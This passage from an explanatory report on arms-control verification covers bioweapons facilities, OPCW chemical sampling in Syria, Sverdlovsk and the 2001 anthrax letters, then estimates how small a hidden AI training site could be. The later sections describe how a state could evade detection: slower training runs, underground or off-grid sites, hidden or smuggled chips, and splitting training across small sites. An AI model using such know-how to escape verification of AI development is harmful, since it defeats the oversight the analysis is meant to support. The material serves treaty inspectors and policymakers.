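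The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, the largest in history, used far bigger facilities. In the 1980s it built a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to produce anthrax in wartime. The plant had ten 20,000-litre fermenters and employed hundreds of people. Ken Alibek, who directed it before moving to the United States in 1992, said it could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a single wartime production run of less than a year. The buildings were plainly visible from above, but they stood beside a civilian biological factory, and American officials did not get inside until 1995.

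Although a few kilograms of agent could be significant, Soviet planners wanted 300 tonnes because their war plans covered whole regions and had to allow for agent that decayed in storage or blew the wrong way. A government with more limited aims could manage with much less. Stepnogorsk therefore does not show how small a biological arsenal can be, but it is evidence that well-resourced professionals did not trust a small one to meet their needs.

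### Skill as a limit

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who has studied the Soviet and American programmes, argues that floor space and equipment are the wrong things to measure. In her view, biological weapons programmes are limited by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working alongside others and cannot fully write down. How a programme is organised determines whether that skill spreads. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, finds that these factors constrained small programmes, including Aum's and South Africa's, in the same way as large ones. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because people who must hide their work cannot freely consult colleagues or recruit the specialists they lack.

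The publisher's summary of her later book of the same name goes further, saying that such programmes rarely achieve the expected results, no matter how much their sponsors invest (Ouagrham-Gormley 2015).

Stepnogorsk fits her argument well. Its staff received a proven process and experienced people from older military plants, but still needed several years to make the process work at the new plant. Aum fits less neatly. Bleek attributes the sect's failure as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the work, and a group that cultivated hundreds of tonnes of liquid without securing a harmful strain is a poor guide to what a competent one would do. Bacchus is also consistent with her theory, which predicts that a professionally run project can succeed with ordinary equipment, though the project's use of such equipment is sometimes taken as evidence against her.

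There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on this argument. First, programmes that succeeded in secret are missing from the historical record, so the known cases probably overstate how often small ones fail. Second, "expected results" is a demanding standard. Iraq's biological weapons disappointed in many respects, but the country still filled bombs and warheads with them. Third, skill can be concentrated in one person. In 2001 someone killed five people in the United States by posting anthrax spores in a handful of letters. The FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist with access to a well-equipped defence laboratory, but he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, he used an existing laboratory and needed no separate hidden plant.

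Ouagrham-Gormley has also argued that new tools do not remove the barrier, because each creates problems that require new expertise to handle. George Mason University's (2024) summary of a podcast with her extends this argument to AI. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so that part of her case needs newer evidence than last century's programmes can provide.

The argument is only partly reassuring for a treaty inspectorate. It implies that a small site is less likely to succeed, especially if amateurs run it, but the site is no easier to find. A government that employs experienced weapons scientists has the skill that Aum lacked and can put a few of them in an ordinary building. In that case, inspectors would do better to track the scientists than the buildings, as UNSCOM sometimes did in Iraq by interviewing people who had worked on the programmes.

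| Site and output | Floor area | Staff | Cost | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satyan 7: 70 tonnes of sarin planned, never achieved | One dedicated building | Sect scientists and ordinary followers | About $10 million (rough) | Smells, reported damage to plants, large chemical stocks |
| Tokyo batch: about 5 litres of sarin | A laboratory | A few sect members | Small beside that of the plant | None reported before the attack |
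| Aum's biological effort: hundreds of tonnes of liquid, no known working agent | Laboratories and large home-made tanks | A virologist and other sect members | Part of a weapons budget of millions of dollars | Fumes and residue in 1993, otherwise unnoticed |
| Project Bacchus: about 1 kilogram of harmless powder | One small disused building | A small team | About $1.6 million | Purchases unnoticed, other measurements unpublished |
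| Stepnogorsk: capacity of about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent | An industrial complex | Hundreds | No reliable public figure | Large buildings visible from above, beside a civilian factory |

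## What samples can prove: Syria and Sverdlovsk

Inspectors can still take samples at a weapons site after its owners have emptied it. A wipe from the inside of a tank or a handful of soil may hold traces of a weapon long after it is gone, and with chemical weapons, those traces can be enough to show that a declaration is false. Laboratories can identify a microbe just as precisely, but inspectors usually learn less from the result about what its owner was doing.

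### From a swab to a finding

Suppose inspectors suspect that a disused tank once held sarin. They wipe the inside with a clean pad, seal the pad in a container, and record where and when they took the sample. They also keep an unused pad from the same packet to show that the sarin did not come from their own supplies. Host officials may watch and keep part of the sample for their own tests. From then on, everyone who handles the container checks its seal and signs for it. This record is the chain of custody, and any gap in it lets the accused state claim that someone tampered with the evidence.

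According to the OPCW laboratory's outline, *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, analysts often have to extract the chemicals with a solvent such as water or dichloromethane. They then inject the extract into a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph drives the mixture through a long, thin tube, where different compounds travel at different speeds. The spectrometer breaks each compound into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Analysts compare the pattern of fragments with a reference database, which by the OPCW's count holds checked data on more than 5,000 chemicals covered by the treaty's schedules.

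In high-stakes cases, such as investigations of alleged use, the OPCW sends portions of the sample to at least two designated laboratories. These are independent laboratories in member states that must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests. Inspectors split a sample into eight portions, which leaves enough for several laboratories and for any later dispute. The OPCW also sends each laboratory control samples, some clean and some spiked with a chemical, without saying which is which. A laboratory that finds nerve agent in a clean control, or misses it in a spiked one, discredits its own results.

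The United States has opted out of part of this system. When the Senate approved the treaty, it barred samples taken on American soil from leaving the country. American laboratories would have to do the analysis, and other governments might not trust them.

Good laboratories can also disagree. In 1998 an American army laboratory found breakdown products of VX on fragments of Iraqi missile warheads. UNSCOM had laboratories in three countries test further fragments. The Swiss laboratory found no trace of VX, and the French one found compounds that might have had another source. The laboratories tested different fragments, so all the results could have been right. Iraq continued to deny that it had ever loaded VX into a warhead.

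### What survives a clean-up

Sarin does not last long in damp conditions because water turns it into isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which slowly becomes methylphosphonic acid. Both acids last far longer than sarin. Several nerve agents can leave methylphosphonic acid, but isopropyl methylphosphonic acid points specifically to sarin. In 1992 investigators collected soil from bomb craters near Birjinni, a Kurdish village in Iraq that aircraft had attacked four years earlier. A British defence laboratory found both acids in the soil, together with traces of mustard gas.

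Similar evidence can survive in the human body. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Fact Sheet Chemical Warfare Agents* (2026) explains that sarin changes quickly, so analysts look for longer-lasting traces of it. Two designated laboratories examined tissue from a woman killed in Syria in August 2013, and both confirmed that sarin had poisoned her.

A production line also leaves impurities, such as leftover ingredients and by-products of unwanted reactions. They soak into paint, rubber seals and concrete, where washing or bleach may not reach them. Because different production methods leave different impurities, analysts can sometimes work out how someone made an agent. But a trace rarely shows when the agent was there or how much of it there was. Samples also decay in storage, and the OPCW has asked its scientific advisers when stored samples stop giving credible results.

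A full analysis of a sample from a company's reactor would also reveal its solvents and catalysts, so inspectors can run the equipment in a restricted mode that compares the sample only with treaty-relevant chemicals. But in this mode they cannot identify an agent that is missing from the database. Before 2019, an analysis restricted to listed chemicals would have missed the Novichok agents.

### Syria's declaration

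Rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, on 21 August 2013. Estimates of the dead range from 1,144 to 1,466, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. Syria joined the CWC weeks later to avoid American air strikes. It declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader chemical weapons talks* (2025). Ships took the declared chemicals abroad in 2014 to be destroyed, and the OPCW eventually verified that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

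In May 2015 Reuters reported that samples inspectors had taken at a Syrian military research site contained chemicals linked to sarin and VX, although Syria had not told the OPCW of any such agents there. In 2020 inspectors found an undeclared nerve agent in large storage containers at a production site that Syria said it had never used to make chemical weapons. The OPCW judged Syria's explanations inadequate.

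By September 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times and 20 issues were still open, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). That summer Syria told the OPCW that an Israeli missile strike had hit a former production site and destroyed, among other objects, two gas cylinders from a 2018 chlorine attack in the town of Douma. Inspectors had last seen the cylinders at a different site and told Syria not to move them. Whether or not Syria's account was true, nobody could test the cylinders again.

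The samples showed convincingly that the declaration was incomplete. Sarin does not occur in nature and has no civilian use, so a government has few innocent explanations for it. But the OPCW could not determine from the samples how much agent Syria had made or where it was keeping any that remained.

### The argument over hexamine

Some investigators also hoped that samples would show who had made the sarin used in the attacks. Syria made sarin by mixing a precursor called DF with isopropanol, a common alcohol. The reaction releases hydrogen fluoride, an acid that corrodes containers and munitions. Syria used hexamine to absorb the acid and had declared about 80 tonnes of hexamine. United Nations inspectors found hexamine in samples from Ghouta.

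Dan Kaszeta, a chemical weapons specialist, argued that this pointed to the government, since he knew of no other sarin programme that had used hexamine. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that hexamine is a common industrial chemical. It is used in fuel tablets for camping stoves and to make the military explosive RDX, so the traces could have come from the charge that burst the rockets. Postol's objection weakens the case based on hexamine alone, but it does not explain the more distinctive impurities analysts later found in Syrian sarin.

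These impurities became evidence after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. A joint United Nations and OPCW investigation had laboratories compare samples from the town with DF from the stocks Syria had surrendered in 2014. Both contained unusual impurities that came from the way Syria made its DF. In October 2017 the investigators concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with DF from Syria's original stockpile. They could make the comparison only because they had a sample of that stockpile.

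Even a good match does not identify the attacker, because the attacker could in principle have stolen the precursor. The investigators also relied on the crater, witness accounts and evidence of aircraft movements when they held the government responsible. Russia rejected their findings and vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

Hexamine turned up again in May 2026, this time beside equipment for mixing and storing chemical weapons. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reported the discovery, citing Mohamad Katoub, Syria's envoy to the OPCW. The discovery supports the view that the old government used hexamine to make sarin, though traces of hexamine elsewhere could still have another source. The OPCW was still analysing the chemicals found that month.

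### After Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to help find whatever remained of his chemical weapons. OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. That October, the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* described evidence of a nerve agent at a previously undeclared site as alarming.

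The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, reports that only 7 of the 26 issues raised since 2014 had been resolved. Besides the 26 locations that Syria had declared, more than 100 others might have been involved. Inspectors had visited more than 20 and collected 19 samples. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product in samples from decaying, buried barrels, and later found a second agent. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the authorities reported them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

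In early May, OPCW inspectors went to undeclared sites in coastal and central Syria and found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026). Syria said they resembled those used in Ghouta in 2013 and in a 2017 attack in Hama province. By then the authorities had detained 18 people, including senior officers and former weapons scientists.

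Arab News reports that in June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its supervision since 2014. *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (News, 2026) quotes the American envoy as saying that the weapons awaiting destruction included empty bombs and rockets of types linked to the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta.

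The OPCW had not finished its search by November. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference of members on 24 November that early that month a team had identified more equipment probably used to make or deliver chemical weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) also reports that Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

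Russia has disputed the findings throughout. According to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026), Russia's UN ambassador said in September that the OPCW was determined to find hidden weapons so that it could accuse the former government. The new authorities have an interest in blaming Assad, and in July they regained the rights in the OPCW that Syria lost in 2021. But the suspicions began long before they took power, and OPCW inspectors took samples and examined munitions themselves.

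For a decade, samples had given inspectors reason to doubt Syria's declaration. They found the bombs only after a new government opened the sites and its archives and let them question people who had worked on the programme.

### Sverdlovsk

In the spring of 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city with a military microbiology facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence blamed spores that had escaped from the facility. Investigators did not get inside. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, so finding the bacterium in the victims would not have shown which explanation was right.

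How the anthrax had entered the victims' bodies was more informative, because anthrax from contaminated meat mainly attacks the gut, while inhaled spores attack the chest. But the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States, where several scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. Two Russian pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue and notes from the autopsies. In 1993 they and American colleagues reported that the damage in 42 victims pointed to inhalation.

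Meselson led a team to the city to find out where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) describes how the team started from a list of the dead that officials had used to compensate families, then asked relatives and survivors where each patient had lived and worked in early April. Most had spent their days in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Farm animals had died along the same line, in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, rather than mostly downwind of the facility.

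The map was strong evidence that the spores had come from the facility, but it could not show what the facility had been doing with them. Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram had escaped, possibly only a few milligrams, though other estimates were much higher. A laboratory testing vaccines might handle an amount that small. The evidence of a weapons programme came from people, including President Boris Yeltsin, who acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, and Ken Alibek, who said that workers drying anthrax for weapons had failed to replace a filter.

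In 1998 the American geneticist Paul Jackson and colleagues reported finding the genes that make anthrax dangerous in preserved tissue from 11 victims. They also examined another gene, in which a short stretch varies in length between strains, and found at least four of the five variants then known. A single strain has only one variant, so the victims seemed to have inhaled a mixture. This would be odd in an outbreak from one infected herd, but less surprising near a plant that worked with several strains. The result was suggestive rather than conclusive, because it rested on a short stretch of old, damaged DNA.

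Later researchers identified the bacteria more precisely. Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, placed the strain from one patient in one of 12 known subgroups and found a mutation that marked a new lineage. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, compared a whole genome with a large collection of others. The strain closely resembled natural ones, and they found no sign that anyone had engineered it to resist drugs. Someone with only the genome could have thought the strain came from a farm outbreak.

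### The anthrax letters

The FBI had much better samples after the anthrax attacks of 2001. It had the powder itself, in envelopes with threatening notes, which made the sender's intent clear without laboratory work. Investigators still had to find out where the spores had come from.

All the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which researchers had shared among many laboratories. When scientists grew the spores on plates, a small minority of colonies looked different from the rest. These colonies carried mutations. The FBI commissioned tests for four of these mutations, then collected more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories known to hold it. Of the 947 samples that gave clear results, eight contained all four mutations. The FBI traced all eight to a flask labelled RMR-1029, which Bruce Ivins kept at the US Army's research institute in Maryland.

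The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed this work at the FBI's request. It reported in February 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link to the flask and supported one, but that the Justice Department had overstated how conclusive it was. The FBI had not explored thoroughly enough whether the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The council also criticised how the samples were collected. Laboratories had chosen material from their own stocks, following imprecise instructions, and a guilty person could have sent the wrong sample. The council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

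Even a certain match would have traced the spores only to the flask. The spores in the letters had been grown at least once more after leaving it, and other people had had access to material from the flask. The case against Ivins therefore also relied on evidence such as his late nights in the laboratory.

### Possession and purpose

A treaty inspector faces a harder task than the FBI did, since there may be no letter and no victim. Anthrax in the soil outside a plant may have come from infected cattle that once grazed there, and a defensive laboratory may hold anthrax legally, since the BWC lets it keep dangerous strains for testing vaccines and treatments.

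Defensive laboratories may hold sarin too, so the difference between biology and chemistry is partly legal. The CWC requires governments to declare facilities that make sarin for defensive research, and inspectors can compare what they find with the declaration. The BWC has no such requirement. If it did, an undeclared stock of anthrax would be easier to challenge, but inspectors would still have to judge what a declared stock was for.

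A clean result is also less reassuring in biology than in chemistry. Staff can sterilise a fermenter, store a vial of the culture elsewhere and grow it again after the inspectors leave. Fragments of DNA may remain, but they prove little at a plant that is allowed to use the organism. Inspectors may find no trace of recent weapons work on a first visit, as happened at Iraq's Daura vaccine plant.

Sampling also worries drug companies, because a competitor who obtained a few living cells of a proprietary strain could grow its own supply. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing on site only for the DNA of listed organisms, then destroying the sample. This would work much like the restricted mode in chemistry, and would likewise miss anything not on the list. If the test found a listed organism in a laboratory that was allowed to have it, inspectors would still not know what the laboratory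 was using it for.

A biological sample reveals far more when it comes from an object with no peaceful use. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had filled five missile warheads with anthrax. Laboratories then found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven, and Iraq changed its figure to 16.

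## How large a hidden AI training site would have to be

Inspectors have to find a building before they can take a sample or examine a chip there. The largest AI sites are easy to find. Colossus 2, a data center that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 946 MW of power for its computing hardware, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first in September 2026, but by November Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, had passed it with about 1,037 MW. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

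A state that wanted to train a model in secret would build a much smaller site. The minimum size depends on how much computing the model needs, how long the state is willing to wait, and how good its methods are.

### What outsiders can see

Epoch learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and commercial databases. It then looks at satellite images, building permits and company disclosures, and sometimes at drone or thermal images. The biggest sites go from empty land to working data center in under two years, so a series of satellite images shows the whole construction.

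Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the fans, chillers and towers that remove it stand outdoors or on the roof. Analysts can estimate a site's power from the number and type of these units. If Epoch knows which chips a site has and how many, it uses a more reliable method, multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Epoch estimates that about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that means a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW.

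The power supply also attracts attention. xAI got Colossus 2 started with gas turbines it installed across the state line in Mississippi, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes.

All this works well on companies that have no reason to hide. By September 2026, Epoch's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The other 56 percent is not necessarily secret, because Epoch mostly leaves out sites that will need less than about 100 MW when finished, and it says that smaller ones are harder to find. Other lists of data centers vary in completeness and accuracy, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as a useful independent check on them.

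### The sum for a hidden site

The number of chips a training run needs is

chips = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

where C is the compute in FLOP. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip sustains in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

As of September 2025, Epoch's largest published estimate of the compute used to train any model was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a standard unit, has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A training run of that size therefore needs about 145,000 such chips for 100 days, or 40,000 for a year. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the server's power, the site needs about 200 MW for the short run and 55 MW for the long one. *Mechanisms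 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a similar figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s.

These numbers assume one run that works the first time. A real team also needs chips for experiments and failed attempts, so it would have to build a bigger site or take longer. But an agreement might ban runs far smaller than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and then a violator would need far fewer chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international limits on AI. Four would ban training runs above a compute limit, set at 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two. The same calculation gives the smallest site that could break each limit.

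| Training run (FLOP) | Chips and power for 100 days | Chips and power for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 chips, 400 MW | 79,000 chips, 110 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 chips, 200 MW | 40,000 chips, 55 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 chips, 4 MW | 790 chips, 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 290 chips, 0.4 MW | 79 chips, 0.1 MW |

The minimum size of a covert AI training site therefore depends partly on the limit negotiators set. Inspectors enforcing the 10²⁷ FLOP limit would be looking for something like a large factory, but a limit of 10²⁴ would require them to find a few server racks, which would fit easily in a building like the one that housed Project Bacchus. The lower limit would also be very strict by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it projected that about 30 models would have passed that level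 by the start of 2027.

### Satellites and electricity meters

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Their estimate is again based on cooling. A 10 MW data center fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual.

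A 1 MW site would not look unusual, because it can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, about 100 H100s and their cooling fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The evidence for the 10 MW line is thin and comes mainly from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Recognising a data center in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one.

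Electricity records could help where the utility cooperates. Most buildings use more power by day than by night, while a data center in steady use draws about the same amount around the clock. But so do cold stores, telephone exchanges, some factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW.

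The number of sites to check rises quickly as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At 241 visits a year, the OPCW's target for industry, an inspectorate would take five and a half years to visit 1,325 sites and more than 120 years to visit 30,000.

An undeclared 55 MW data center would be suspicious in itself, like Mahley's unlisted chemical plants, because few data centers are that large and their owners have little reason to leave them off a list. Millions of ordinary businesses use at least as much electricity as a 0.1 MW site.

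A government could try to hide a site and its cooling towers by building underground or inside an existing industrial complex, and it could generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power a large site off the grid. Surveys that detect underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other kinds of tunnel.

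With this kind of effort in mind, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, though they expect one of 100,000 to be difficult to conceal. They give no probability for either claim and say concealment is under-investigated. In the example, extending the training run from 100 days to a year reduces the site from 145,000 chips, which is above their range, to 40,000, which is within it. A violator therefore benefits a great deal from training more slowly.

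### Counting the chips

Inspectors who cannot find the building might still notice that chips are missing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, recommends tracking chips rather than data centers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that many data centers do not train AI at all, and that the chip supply chain is easier to watch because it has so few firms.

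Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's ownership data to estimate how many advanced AI chips could be hidden. Of the 20.2 million worldwide, Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million were somewhere in China, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They offer this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

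The bound of a million chips is not reassuring, because it is about seven times what the 100-day run requires. It is an estimate based on public data, so governments with access to sales records could presumably lower it. But a list of owners does not show where the chips are, and a state could hide chips it owns.

American export controls give some idea of how well chip tracking has worked so far. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have been evading the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

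Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left the legal market, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each was likely to sell. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, which agree fairly well, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork. For the first, Epoch assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling had come to light (a note to the same report says 10 to 60 percent), with a median of about 25 percent. It chose these numbers partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

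One case closely resembles the material balances that UNSCOM drew up in Iraq. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

A treaty might do better than this, because it would require China to stop dealers who can now sell the restricted chips without breaking Chinese law. Smuggled chips also tend to end up scattered, so 660,000 of them are not the same as one hidden site of that size. One dealer told the *New York Times* of companies that ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another told of a single order for 2,000. But these smugglers were private businesses, and a government preparing to cheat could buy through many companies for years before signing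 a treaty.

Future chips should be easier to track, because inspectors can follow each one from the factory to its data center. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if this worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The agreement's success would then depend on how many chips that search missed.

### The odds of catching one

The most optimistic public figure comes from Plan A, a detailed scenario for a US-China agreement by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centers and chipmakers' customer records can be used to trace the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarize the plan, say that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centers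 that states could declare. Both accounts describe the same group's work, so they do not confirm each other, and the blogger behind *Astral Codex Ten* wrote some of Plan A.

A search that found 98.5 percent of the world's 20.2 million chips would miss about 300,000, enough for two simultaneous 100-day training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each. The number of chips missed matters more than the percentage found, and that number grows with the world's total stock unless the search improves.

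People may be the best source of information on a site that satellites cannot find. Any of the builders, electricians, engineers and researchers involved might talk to a foreign intelligence service or a journalist. This source is also the hardest to quantify, and it is weaker for small sites because they employ fewer people.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centers, and sorts them partly by how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. Combining several weak methods can make detection likely. Suppose, with made-up figures, that satellites have a 50 percent chance of exposing a particular site, electricity data 30 percent, purchase records 40 percent and human sources 50 percent. If these chances are independent, the site has about a 10 percent chance of escaping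 all four (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5).

The detection methods are probably not independent. A state that buries its data center and runs its own generator evades both satellites and electricity data. Baker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rational cheat will look for the part of the system where detection is least likely, so the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of noticing secret training inside a declared data center and a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden one, a cheat who knows this will build a hidden one. More detection methods help only if they cover the route the cheat would take.

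### How the site shrinks

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, for example by improving the design of the model, the training procedure or the data. These gains are called algorithmic efficiency, and they reduce the size of the hidden site in direct proportion. For a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the figures become:

| Gain in efficiency | 100-day run | One-year run |
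|---|---|---|
| None | 145,000 chips, 200 MW | 40,000 chips, 55 MW |
| 3 times | 48,000 chips, 68 MW | 13,000 chips, 18 MW |
| 9 times | 16,000 chips, 23 MW | 4,400 chips, 6 MW |
| 60 times | 2,400 chips, 3.4 MW | 660 chips, 0.9 MW |

Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 times to about 60 times. At 3 times a year, the power needed for the one-year run falls below the 10 MW threshold within two years, and at 60 times it does so in about five months. Forecasts of how long hidden sites will remain detectable therefore depend more on the rate of gain than on any assumption about satellites.

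The estimates differ so much largely because they measure different things. The low ones mostly measure how much less compute a newer method needs to predict text as accurately as an older one. The high ones measure how much less compute later developers needed to match a leading model's score on tests of ability. Developers who are catching up have advantages the leader did not. They know the result is possible, and they can train on text written by stronger models. A hidden project might have the same advantages, as long as strong models and published research remain available to copy from.

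The high estimates are more relevant to planning inspections, because inspectors care about what a violator could do with a given number of chips. But they may exaggerate the violator's progress, since a model that has learned from a stronger one can do well on tests and still be worse at unfamiliar work. Inspectors would be unwise to rely on either the highest or the lowest estimates.

States could try to slow the gains by restricting research. *Astral Codex Ten* argues that some cheap measures would help but that stopping progress entirely could require authoritarian methods. It also warns that once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, no agreement can work between states that distrust each other, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

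Chips improve too, though this matters less for a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart report that chip performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this would cut the power needed to train a given model by a factor of almost five a year. But the chips already hidden don't improve, and some will break, so the violator benefits only by getting new chips, which inspectors would be tracking from the factory.

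Chemical inspectors have not faced this problem. The CWC's reporting thresholds still make sense after almost 30 years because making a tonne of mustard gas takes about as much thiodiglycol as it did in 1997. A compute threshold that was adequate when a treaty was signed would be three times too high a year later, even on the slowest of the estimates above.

### Spreading the work over several sites

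A violator could also split a training run between sites, each too small to notice. Companies already split runs between large sites. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers in 2023, over its own fast network. A secret project would find this harder because the chips need to exchange so much data.

In ordinary training, the chips combine their adjustments to the weights after every step, and a run has many thousands of steps. For a model with 400 billion weights, one full exchange is 800 gigabytes, which takes nearly two hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. Newer methods let each site train by itself for dozens or hundreds of steps and then send the others a compressed summary of its changes. This greatly reduces the traffic but makes training somewhat less efficient.

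Each site also has a minimum size. Training takes more memory than running a model, commonly around 16 bytes per weight, so the 400-billion-weight model needs about 6.4 terabytes. Holding one copy therefore takes 80 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The operators could split a single copy between sites, but that would increase the traffic between sites again.

The largest public demonstrations of training over the ordinary internet are well behind the frontier. In early 2026, Covenant-72B finished training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and its developers described it as the largest run of its kind. By the usual rule of thumb, it took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about a thousandth of 5 × 10²⁶ and less than half the strictest proposed limit. A state could do much better than a loose group of participants, since it could buy identical chips and lay its own cables.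 The demonstrations show that the method works at a modest scale, but not how well it would work at a thousand times that scale.

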